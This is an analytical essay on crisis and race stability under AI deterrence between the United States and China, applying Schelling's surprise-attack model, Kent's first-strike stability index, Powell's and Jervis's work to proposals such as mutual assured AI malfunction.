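# Crisis stability and first-mover incentives under AI deterrence

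## Threats against AI projects and the two ways of moving first

AI deterrence means discouraging a state from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to disable its AI projects or to retaliate in another way. The idea borrows from nuclear strategy, and strategists began to discuss it widely in 2025. Much of the debate since then has been about whether such threats are practical, lawful or believable. Stability is a narrower question about how leaders react when the United States and China each threaten to disable the other's most advanced AI project. If the threats make leaders more nervous rather than calmer, they may decide to act before the other side does instead of waiting.

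The threats concern projects that might produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all of them.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known version of AI deterrence is mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

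They expect states to threaten sabotage, in rising steps. A state could start with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training runs, go on to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems, and bomb the data centres as a last resort. The trigger is an aggressive bid by one state for sole dominance in AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) made this trigger more definite. They would tie the threat to "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems carry out AI research with no human researchers involved. They consider "AGI" too vague to serve as a line.

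The case for expecting restraint is that no major power could trust a rival that alone held superintelligence, so each would want to stop the other from getting it. Each also has the means, the argument goes, because frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in large, hot buildings, most labs have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A government that expects to lose its project to sabotage has less to gain from trying to get superintelligence first, so it should hold back or choose slower and less alarming methods.

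The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after being hit first. But instead of threatening to retaliate after an attack, as under MAD, a state under MAIM threatens to act while its rival's project is still unfinished and nobody has attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja conclude that MAIM can work without retaliation, and without the victim knowing who the saboteur was, because the risk of losing the project is enough to discourage the attempt. They claim less for MAIM than MAD's record would suggest, expecting it to hold for some years, until states can move to arrangements they can verify.

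MAIM is a forecast as well as a recommendation. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a popular version of the argument published in TIME, predicts that MAIM will become the default regime as governments recognize the possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the temptation to sabotage would exist with or without their proposal, and that escalation ladders, inspections and talks about red lines would give it some order.

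### The strike and the sprint

A state that decides not to wait can strike or sprint. A strike here means any cyber, covert or military attack meant to disable a rival's AI project or forces. A sprint is an all-out effort to reach a decisive AI capability before rivals can match or stop it. The state that is behind usually has more reason to strike, and the state that is ahead usually has more reason to sprint, but one government could do both by sabotaging a rival's project while running its own.

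Both ideas have advocates in Washington. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, described a debate with proposals ranging from an AGI "Manhattan Project" to a policy of military preemption to keep anyone from building AGI (CNAS, 2025). Barnett and Scher (2025) also treat the two as separate futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In one, a US national project races to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. In the other, which they model partly on MAIM, AI progress is slow because countries threaten to sabotage each other. They rate the risk of war as high in both.

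A sprint gives the rival a reason to strike, and a state that expects a strike has a reason to sprint sooner or in secret. Measures that reduce one temptation often do not reduce the other.

Protecting an AI project from attack makes a rival less tempted to strike it but makes its owner more tempted to sprint. As a simple example, suppose a state moves its largest data centre under a mountain, though Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that anyone could do this easily, given the size of the buildings and the heat they give off. If the move cuts the chance that a rival's strike would stop the project from 90% to 30%, the rival gains much less by striking, but a sprint's chance of surviving an attack rises from 10% to 70%. Leaving the data centre in the open has the reverse effect, which is one reason Hendrycks and Khoja ask states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic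 escalation. Strategists dispute whether leaving projects exposed in this way keeps the peace.

### Terms from nuclear strategy

Each of the two moves has its own kind of stability. A confrontation has *crisis stability* when neither side gains by attacking first. In the late 1950s the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that the nuclear balance lacked it, because a surprise Soviet attack might destroy most US bombers on their bases. A rivalry has *race stability* when neither side gains by suddenly speeding up its own development. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 promoted race stability by restricting missile defences, which gave each superpower less reason to rush out new missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. In the mountain example, crisis stability improves but race stability gets worse.

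*Second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable damage after absorbing an attack, largely answered Wohlstetter's worry. The United States gained a secure form of it from 1960, when it began deploying Polaris missile submarines that Soviet forces could not realistically find and sink all at once. A data centre provides no comparable ability, so a state that loses one has to retaliate with some other weapon, and the choice of weapon matters a good deal.

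Strategists also sort first strikes by motive. An attack is *preemptive* if the attacker believes the enemy is about to attack. General Curtis LeMay, who led the US Strategic Air Command for most of the 1950s, was describing this kind when he said he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them massing. An attack is *preventive* if the attacker expects the enemy to become stronger later. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that American officials considered such an attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme before it had produced a bomb.

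Writers on AI do not always distinguish prevention from preemption. Hendrycks and colleagues speak of "preventive sabotage" in their original paper, while Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. By the usual definitions, disabling an unfinished project is preventive. Hendrycks and Khoja use the stronger word because they expect states to regard a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence, so the last stage of the project would look much like preparation for an attack. Whether governments would share this view matters because a leader who believes an attack is coming has far less time to think than one worried about the balance of power in five years.

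The prize is a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. The nearest Cold War case is the American atomic monopoly, which TIME puts at roughly four years. It fell short because the Soviet Union was still able to blockade West Berlin during that time. Hendrycks and Khoja think superintelligence could go further and undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. In a later CNAS study, *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes is more cautious about AGI, the step before superintelligence. He argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, and might sometimes fail.

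Two more terms describe conditions that would increase the advantage of moving first. *Offense dominance* means that attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, as it was with long-range nuclear missiles, which cost less to build than to shoot down. A *fast takeoff* is a rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within weeks or months. The Cold War has no good parallel for a fast takeoff. The closest is perhaps the sudden end of the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb earlier than most US analysts had expected.

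### The situation in late 2026

The United States leads in AI, China is second, and everyone else is far behind. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the United States about 75% of the world's GPU cluster performance (a measure of the computing power available for AI) and China 15%, as of May 2025. The gap in the quality of their best models is smaller, probably a matter of months. Segal also points out that private companies do most of the AI development in America. US firms invested more than $109 billion in AI in 2024, while the federal government's non-defence AI research budget for fiscal 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion. A foreign threat against the American AI project would therefore be a threat against a handful of companies, and an American sprint would need their cooperation.

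Washington and Beijing both talk about AI as a contest. President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins." Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes this alongside Beijing's newest five-year plan, which makes AI central to a national push for the "commanding heights" of research and technology. The Pentagon's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 mentions "the AI arms race" only in passing, in a sentence about system architecture. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, objects that Pentagon officials assumed the race without arguing for it. China's goal in the race is less clear. Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but he does not think China's AI community is organised around it as Silicon Valley is.

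The same two governments have also begun to talk about the risks. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. According to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), when Xi visited Washington in September they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, and the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. After a third meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

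These are modest steps. Lonergan observes that the dialogue and the channel include no enforcement or verification and would not restrain either side's AI development. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments did not make clear in September which incidents would justify using the channel. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls continued after the Shenzhen meeting.

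The nuclear agreements that once steadied such rivalries have weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and this year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says that nuclear-armed states are responding to the growing risks by investing more in deterrence. China, which is expanding its arsenal, tested a missile over the Pacific in July.

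No state appears to have declared a policy of AI deterrence. The closest thing is a debate among analysts, which had become heated by late summer 2026. In *Superpowers and AGI*, published on August 27, Stokes recommended that the United States run a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. At an online event about a week later, he said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. The options he discussed went as far as military strikes on Chinese data centres, which he acknowledged could lead to a full-scale war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project On Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, called the idea reckless.

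Within days, Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's state-run *Global Times*, responded that Beijing should treat an attack on its data centres as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases and data centres in the Asia-Pacific, and against targets in the United States. He said he wanted to prevent a war by making the consequences of an attack clear. The exchange resembled a deterrent relationship, although it was between a think-tank researcher and a newspaper columnist, not governments. *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 愛傳媒, covers it in some detail.

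States can prepare for sabotage without announcing a doctrine, and the United States and China each accuse the other of doing so in cyberspace. In August 2026, American authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used against critical US infrastructure. *China rejects US cyber smear*, a *Global Times* article (Feng, 2026), reports that China's foreign ministry rejected the charge and accused the National Security Agency of attacking China's National Time Service Center and positioning itself for larger disruption. Neither accusation concerned an AI project.

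## How fear of attack can make attacking first rational

Two governments that prepare to sabotage each other might end up in a fight that neither wants. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied this kind of problem in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. He looked for a model in which two rational players fall victim to what they expect of each other. The paper became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980).

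The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. Neither has any reason to shoot except to avoid being shot, but either may do so because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other suspects that he is about to.

### The threshold for attacking

Suppose a leader can attack now or wait. Let P be the value of peace, F the value of striking first and S the value of being struck, where P is the highest and S the lowest. The leader believes that if he waits, the enemy will attack with probability p.

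Attacking gives F. Waiting gives P with probability 1 − p and S with probability p, so its average value is (1 − p)P + pS. Attacking is better when F is larger than this average, which rearranges to:

p > (P − F) / (P − S)

The numerator is what the leader loses by attacking an enemy who would have kept the peace, and the denominator is what he loses by not attacking if the enemy does.

Suppose the payoffs are P = 0 for peace, F = −40 for striking first and S = −100 for being struck. The threshold probability of attack, above which striking first is better than waiting, is then 40/100, or 0.4. A leader who puts the chance of an attack at 35% should wait, and one who puts it at 45% should strike, even though peace would have been better. If the country protects its forces better, so that S rises to −50, the threshold rises to 40/50, or 0.8. The leader can then tolerate twice the risk of attack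 before striking, although the enemy's intentions and the payoff from striking first haven't changed.

Schelling's rule is a little more general because it lets the payoff from attacking depend on whether the enemy attacks at the same time. A state should wait as long as the odds of an enemy attack are lower than the ratio of the loss from attacking when the enemy would not have to the loss from waiting when the enemy attacks. In his main example, peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a simultaneous attack 0 and being surprised −0.5. Both losses are then 0.5, so a state should wait as long as the probability of an enemy attack is below 50%. If striking first is worth F whatever the enemy does, his rule reduces to the formula above.

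### How one side's fear reaches the other

The enemy is making the same calculation. Suppose each side has a threshold of 0.4 and knows there is a 20% chance that the other will attack for reasons unrelated to fear, such as a blunder or an irrational leader. Each side's estimate of the chance of attack seems like it should rise above 20%, because each must also allow for an attack by a frightened enemy, who must allow for the same thing in turn.

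Schelling looked for this multiplier and found that it does not exist when both players are rational and know the basic risks. If both risks are below the threshold, each side can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so a 20% risk stays at 20%. If one risk is above the threshold, the state facing it should attack, and its rival can work this out and attacks too, so war becomes certain. With a threshold of 40%, raising the risk one side faces from 39% to 41% makes war certain, however small the risk the other side faces.

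One frightened state is therefore enough to make a confrontation unstable. Suppose state A has exposed forces and should strike first if it puts the chance of an attack by state B above 40%. B's forces are well protected, so its threshold is 80%. If A puts the chance of an attack by B at 45%, A should strike. B, knowing this, now expects an attack with near certainty and should strike as well. B might have avoided the war by protecting its own forces even better, so that A had less to gain by striking first, or by making A's forces safer. Schelling accepted this odd consequence and suggested that a state might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system. In one of his examples, a state does better if it loses the ability to surprise its enemy, because it then has no reason to strike first and the enemy knows it.

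Long confrontations are more dangerous than short ones. Schelling also tried a version in which the two sides take turns, with a small chance of an unprovoked attack at each turn. Whether a state should strike first then depends on the total risk over all the remaining turns. With a threshold of 40%, a 5% risk per turn is tolerable over five turns, when the total is about 23%, but not over ten, when it is just over 40%. A state that foresees ten turns should therefore strike at the first one.

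The gradual spiral that Schelling first had in mind does occur if people shoot from nervousness instead of calculation, because each man's nervousness then depends on how nervous the other looks. It can also occur when a divided government decides by vote or when governments rely on imperfect warning systems.

Warning systems matter most here. A radar operator can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for a plane, and on a fixed budget, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A government that grows more afraid of attack will accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Its rival sees the danger increase and accepts more false alarms too.

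In a simplified version, suppose each side has a 5% chance of attacking for unrelated reasons, plus half the chance it sees of the other side attacking. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 50%, above a threshold of 40%. In Schelling's fuller equations, the chances settle only if the product of the two sides' reactions is less than one. Both sides would gain by making their systems less sensitive, but an agreement to do so is hard to enforce because neither can easily observe the rules the other uses to interpret its own alarms.

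### An index of first-strike stability

Schelling did not estimate how large F and S were for the superpowers' actual forces. Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, and his colleague David Thaler did so in *First-Strike Stability* (RAND, 1989). Kent explains the method in a memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). Analysts of deterrence usually compared what the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first with what it would suffer in peacetime, which was nothing. Kent thought that in a crisis Soviet leaders might instead compare striking first with waiting and being hit, and that American leaders might do the same.

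Kent gave each side a cost for a nuclear exchange:

cost = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − enemy's damage)

Damage is the share of what a country values (its people, war industry, leadership and some of its forces) that the exchange destroys. The formula includes the second term because leaders would also mind leaving the enemy unharmed, though less than they would mind their own losses. Kent chose the weight of 0.3. If each side loses 70%, the cost to each is 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.30, or 0.79.

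For each side, the index divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second, then multiplies the two ratios. It equals 1 when neither side can lower its cost by going first, and 0 when one side could strike first at no cost to itself.

Consider two equal powers with invented figures. Whichever strikes first loses 60% and destroys 90% of the other.

- Going first costs 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.63.
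- Going second costs 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 1.02.
- Each ratio is about 0.62, and the index is 0.62 × 0.62, or about 0.38.

If both powers send enough additional missile submarines to sea that the side striking first loses 80% in the retaliation, the two costs become 0.83 and 0.96, and the index rises to about 0.75. Kent likewise concluded that, for real forces, sending submarines to sea and bombers to their runways early in a crisis reduces the gain from striking first, even though it may look like preparation for war.

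Kent and his colleagues found that the superpower balance of the 1980s was fairly stable by this measure, and that cutting the number of weapons did not necessarily help. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) argues that the types of forces and how they are based matter more than the totals. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) concludes that missile defences generally reduced stability. Kent describes a "sinkhole" in stability at middling levels of defence, where each side could stop much of a weakened retaliation but not a full first strike. When he showed the chart to a senior official in the US missile defence programme, the official said they wanted to be near the bottom of the sinkhole.

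Kent's index is closely related to Schelling's formula. Because Kent's scheme assigns no loss to peace, each side's ratio is also its threshold, the believed chance of being attacked above which it should strike first. In the first example, that threshold is 62%. Multiplying the two ratios can hide a dangerous imbalance, because an index of 0.38 could also come from one side with a threshold of 38% and another with a threshold of 100%. If both sides believe the risk of attack is 50%, neither should strike in the equal case, but the side with the lower threshold should strike in the unequal one. By Schelling's reasoning, the lower ratio is therefore the more important one to monitor.

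Kent confined the index to the forces themselves and left out stress, bad information and misjudged intentions, which he did not think anyone could quantify. Paul Chrzanowski, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, was more sceptical about the detailed results. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability* (1991), he thought the main lesson, that forces have to be able to survive an attack, was almost self-evident.

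### When a leader can back down

Leaders in a crisis can usually give way instead of attacking or waiting. In *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989), the political scientist Robert Powell found that a first-strike advantage need not lead anyone to strike. He studied a class of games that have such an advantage and are still completely stable, and identified four general conditions that guarantee this stability. He concluded that strategists had focused too narrowly on the advantage of going first, which is only one of several things that determine crisis stability.

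The option of backing down shows how this can happen. Keep the earlier payoffs, with striking first at −40 and being struck at −100, and suppose that a concession costs 20 and reliably ends the danger. A frightened leader then does better by conceding than by attacking, however frightened he is. His rival knows this and has no reason to fear a preemptive attack, so the loop of mutual suspicion does not start. There is still an advantage of 60 in striking first over being struck, but nobody acts on it. (These figures are an illustration and do not come from Powell.)

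Powell's later book chapter, *Stability and the lack of control* (2009 online edition), relaxed the assumption that there are only two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis is certain to be stable if leaders would strike only when they put the probability of war above (M − 1)/M. This threshold is two-thirds for three powers and three-quarters for four, so the guarantee is harder to obtain with more powers. *Crisis stability games* (1993), an article in *Naval Research Logistics*, extended a different model of escalation in two ways, and in both extensions the solution could switch from restraint to preemption when the payoffs or the structure of the game changed.

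The argument for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) also involves backing down. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) lists among MAIM's assumptions that the United States would give way rather than risk a world war. How bad a concession is would depend on what the rival does next. If both sides pause, each loses some time and money. If one side pauses and the other goes on to build superintelligence, the side that paused may be permanently at its rival's mercy. A leader who expected that might value conceding at −90, which would again make attacking, at −40, look better. Powell's finding is therefore less reassuring late in an AI race than early in it, at least if leaders believe what Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to believe about superintelligence. The pause must also be visible, because a rival that suspects a hidden project still has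 something to fear.

### The gain from striking data centres first

Schelling, Kent and Powell were writing about nuclear forces, so most of what follows for AI projects is inference.

At least early in an AI race, a state that lost its largest data centre could still retaliate, because its hackers, agents and missiles are elsewhere. This differs from an attack on bombers at their bases, which destroys the forces that would retaliate. A state that strikes first should therefore expect to lose its own data centres soon afterwards.

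F and S would then be close together. If striking first is worth −45 and being struck is worth −50, the threshold is 0.9, so fear of attack would justify striking first only when an attack was almost certain. Kent's index gives a similar answer. If each side can destroy 80% of the other's AI capacity whatever happens to its own, each side's cost is 0.86 whether it strikes first or second, and the index is exactly 1. An attacker might also suffer sanctions or lose allies. If these made F lower than S, the threshold would be above 1, and even the certainty of being attacked would not justify striking first.

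*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A partial strike would leave the victim with its means of retaliation and much of its AI capacity.

This reasoning covers only fear of attack. A leader who expects peace to end in the rival's dominance also has a preventive motive for attacking first. Such a leader values peace less, which lowers the threshold for attacking even if nobody is planning an attack.

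Several developments could widen the gap between F and S. The most important would be if states came to rely on AI to retaliate. Suppose a state depends on AI systems for its cyberattacks and cyber defences, and runs them in the same few data centres as its research. An attacker could then destroy both the project and the ability to retaliate in one strike. If this raised the value of striking first (F) from −45 to −15 while S stayed at −50, the threshold would drop from 0.9 to 0.3. Chrzanowski saw a similar danger in nuclear forces that rely heavily on sensors and data processing. He warned that "a few critical targets" that greatly improve a retaliatory force could create a new sort of first-strike instability. Keeping copies of the AI systems at scattered military sites would reduce this risk.

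Preparation could have a similar effect. The attacker knows when the attack will begin, so it can back up its models, disconnect its data centres and put its security staff on alert the night before. The retaliation then meets defences that the first strike did not. This resembles Kent's sinkhole, since those defences only have to stop a weakened response. The size of the difference is hard to guess because it depends on how much sabotage the victim had already put in place, such as malicious code planted months earlier.

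The incentive to strike first could also depend on how quickly each side recovers. If a strike set a rival back by two years and retaliation set the attacker back by only six months, striking first would bring a large advantage in a close race. But the leading state may have more to lose from an exchange of sabotage than a follower with fewer data centres, which could weaken its incentive to strike first.

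AI could also make nuclear forces more vulnerable to a first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, describes how AI could help drones and undersea sensors track mobile missiles and submarines. A state that doubted whether its nuclear weapons would survive might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, from the same journal, adds that precise conventional weapons might threaten mobile nuclear forces without anyone using a nuclear weapon first. The temptation to strike would then come from the old nuclear problem that Kent measured, and a threshold calculated for data centres alone would make the situation look much safer than it is.

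False alarms would be a problem even if F and S stayed close together. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, including faulty chips and bugs in the code, and good sabotage would look much the same. As with Schelling's radar operator, the less evidence a government requires before it blames its rival, the more often it will retaliate for an attack that never took place. The anonymity that Hendrycks and Khoja allow for under MAIM makes such mistakes more likely. Anonymity could also tempt outsiders. Schelling mentions work by Arthur Lee Burns on a third party that starts a war between two others with an attack whose author is unclear. A government that wanted to slow both leading AI projects would have a reason to try this.

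## Does mutual vulnerability or offensive advantage keep the peace?

An exposed force makes a nervous leader quicker to attack, which suggests that exposed AI projects are dangerous. Yet the proposal for mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on projects staying exposed. Cold War theory offers support for both views, because it held that vulnerable cities made peace more stable and vulnerable weapons made it less stable.

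### Cities and missiles

Many American strategists came to believe that peace was safest when each superpower could destroy the other's cities but not its weapons. Leaders who expected to lose their cities in retaliation had a strong reason not to start a war. But if they expected to lose their missiles on the ground, they had a reason to fire them early, and their enemies had a reason to hit the missiles first.

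In RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter disagreed with the commentator Richard Rovere, who thought that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter even an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Rovere had tacitly assumed that the ten bombs were certain to get through.

Schelling, in *The strategy of conflict*, noticed that larger arsenals can be safer than smaller ones when the danger is surprise attack, which reverses the usual argument for disarmament. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after a first strike to retaliate adequately, and each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target. If both sides have 200 missiles, an attacker who fires all of them leaves about 100, which is barely enough. If both have 400, about 200 survive, which is more than enough.

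City defences became suspect for a similar reason, since a country that could shield its people from retaliation would be freer to attack. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, another article in the *Texas National Security Review*, suggests that Schelling's theory provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. It also points out that the United States kept trying to coerce its rivals while pursuing stability, although the two goals often conflicted.

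An AI project is both a valuable possession, like a city, and a potential weapon, like a missile. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres with the airfields and missile silos on Cold War target lists, but predicts that some attackers would want to damage the economy or a particular industry instead of the military. If a project is mainly a valuable possession, leaving it exposed gives the rival a hostage and both sides a reason for restraint, but if it is mainly a future weapon, exposure invites an attack.

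An AI project differs from both a Cold War city and an exposed missile. Destroying Moscow would not have made Washington safer, which is why cities were good hostages. Destroying a rival's AI project might make a state much safer, which gives that state a reason to attack even without provocation. But an unfinished project can't be used to strike back, so its owner has less reason to use it in a panic than the owner of an exposed missile has to launch.

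### Jervis's security dilemma

In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis tried to explain when states that only want to be left alone can live in peace. He studied the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. The others respond by arming, and all of them may end up worse off even though none wanted to attack.

Jervis thought the severity of the security dilemma depended partly on the offense-defense balance, which he divided into two questions. The first is whether a state must spend more than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on attack. The second is whether, with existing forces, it is better to strike first or wait to be attacked. The answer to the first mainly affects arms races and the answer to the second mainly affects crises, so the questions correspond roughly to race stability and crisis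 stability.

The other variable was whether states can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. For example, a state can't invade a neighbour with fixed forts, but it can use mobile heavy artillery to destroy the neighbour's forts. When the difference is visible, a peaceful state can protect itself without frightening others, and it gets some warning if a rival starts buying offensive weapons.

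Together the two variables give four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and act like aggressors | A dilemma remains, but rivals can often be safe at the same time |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states get a warning | Doubly stable |

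Nuclear weapons reverse some of these labels. Nobody could defend a city against them, but the certainty of retaliation made attack pointless, which Jervis treated as equivalent to a defensive advantage. He classed a shield for cities as offensive because it would free its owner to attack. He classed submarine-launched missiles as defensive because they could destroy cities in retaliation but were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets and could not find other submarines.

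### Where AI projects fall

Sabotage seems to have the advantage over protection for now. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that defending a frontier project against all the ways a state could disrupt it would take so much time and effort that the project would become less competitive. But the balance is hard to measure. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes several competing measures, including each side's spending, the damage an attack does and the difficulty of carrying it out, and warns that estimates of the cost of attacking vary widely.

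These measures could easily disagree for an AI project. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers monitor their training runs closely and can return to an earlier saved version if someone corrupts one. Attackers may therefore have the advantage if they want to delay a rival by a few weeks but lack it if they want to stop the rival for good.

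Offensive and defensive preparations are hard to tell apart. MIRI notes that AI abilities tend to advance together, so a model built to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive abilities.

Security measures are ambiguous too. A company that locks down its models might be worried about criminals, or it might be preparing to race ahead of its rivals. MAIM needs an awkward middle level of security, which Barnett and Scher describe as strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage each other's projects.

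This puts AI projects close to Jervis's doubly dangerous world. The red line that Hendrycks and Khoja favour, fully automated AI research, can be read as an attempt to escape that world by distinguishing a bid for dominance from ordinary development. It would work only if outsiders could see the difference, but MIRI expects AI's contribution to AI research to increase smoothly, with no obvious day on which the line is crossed.

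### The argument for staying exposed

If easy sabotage discourages a government from seeking dominance, its rival has less reason to fear that it will try. Hendrycks and Khoja think this restraint would be strongest if rivals could also see each other's projects. By contrast, they expect a race between hidden, heavily protected projects to lead to panic and uncontrolled escalation.

They also see protection as a signal. If a state hardened its project while rejecting inspections and ignoring limited sabotage, its rivals would have good evidence of hostile intentions before the project was finished. Protection would also take money and effort away from research. Fear of sabotage might even make governments more willing to accept inspections, because they would want a better way to reassure each other than spying.

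States have agreed before to leave valuable things exposed. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States promised not to fortify its Pacific islands, apart from Hawaii. This left the Philippines open to a Japanese attack but made an American attack on Japan much harder. Jervis regarded the arrangement as at least a temporary success. It helped that both governments could count battleships and see fortifications, and that neither navy could change the balance in a few weeks.

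### Objections and replies

Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, fear that MAIM would create "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror." They think no state would know exactly when a rival's project had become dangerous, so each would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", a phrase Mazarr quotes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

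Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would tempt rational states to attack early or by mistake even without MAIM. This is a fair point about spies and hackers, who would probably prepare for sabotage anyway. The plan for inspections is less convincing. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them, but Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it can't see without inspections. To avoid this problem, a government might have to threaten harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, and its rival would have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

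Jason Ross Arnold makes a related objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers). He argues that MAIM depends on seeing how far a rival has progressed, and that a sudden advance could catch a state off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that this raises the odds of conflict but again attribute the risk to advanced AI in general.

Mazarr and his colleagues add that a state which reaches superintelligence before anyone hits it could then prevent the attack, and so escape the threat altogether. This has no close parallel in nuclear deterrence, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows with a formula. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I the cost of making the attempt. A first strike is worthwhile only if success would bring a gain larger than:

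V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

If D is 100 and I is 1, the gain must exceed 102 to justify a strike with a 50% chance of disarming the enemy, and 910 if the chance is 10%. Forces that can survive an attack therefore mean that almost no gain would justify attacking. According to the paper, the loser of a race to AGI has no comparable protection, since the winner would dominate it in every field and leave it unable to retaliate.

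Whether a state could sprint ahead before its rivals stopped it depends partly on how fast AI advances. Abecassis thinks automated AI research could plausibly produce dangerous abilities too quickly for a rival to notice and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the process at months to years, and that inspections would let states agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster. Abecassis also wants earlier lines, perhaps at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, so the two sides are closer on this than they appear in their essays.

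The sprinter might also fail to escape mutual vulnerability if a rival steals the finished AI or keeps enough protected nuclear weapons to retaliate, two possibilities that Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Wildeford and Delaney's main complaint is that AI deterrence lacks several of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. A missile launch crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming and knows who did it, and the victim's own missiles will survive the attack and reach their targets. The weapons also don't launch themselves, and both sides understand the whole arrangement. Wildeford and Delaney think AI deterrence clearly fails on the red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they are unsure about the other conditions.

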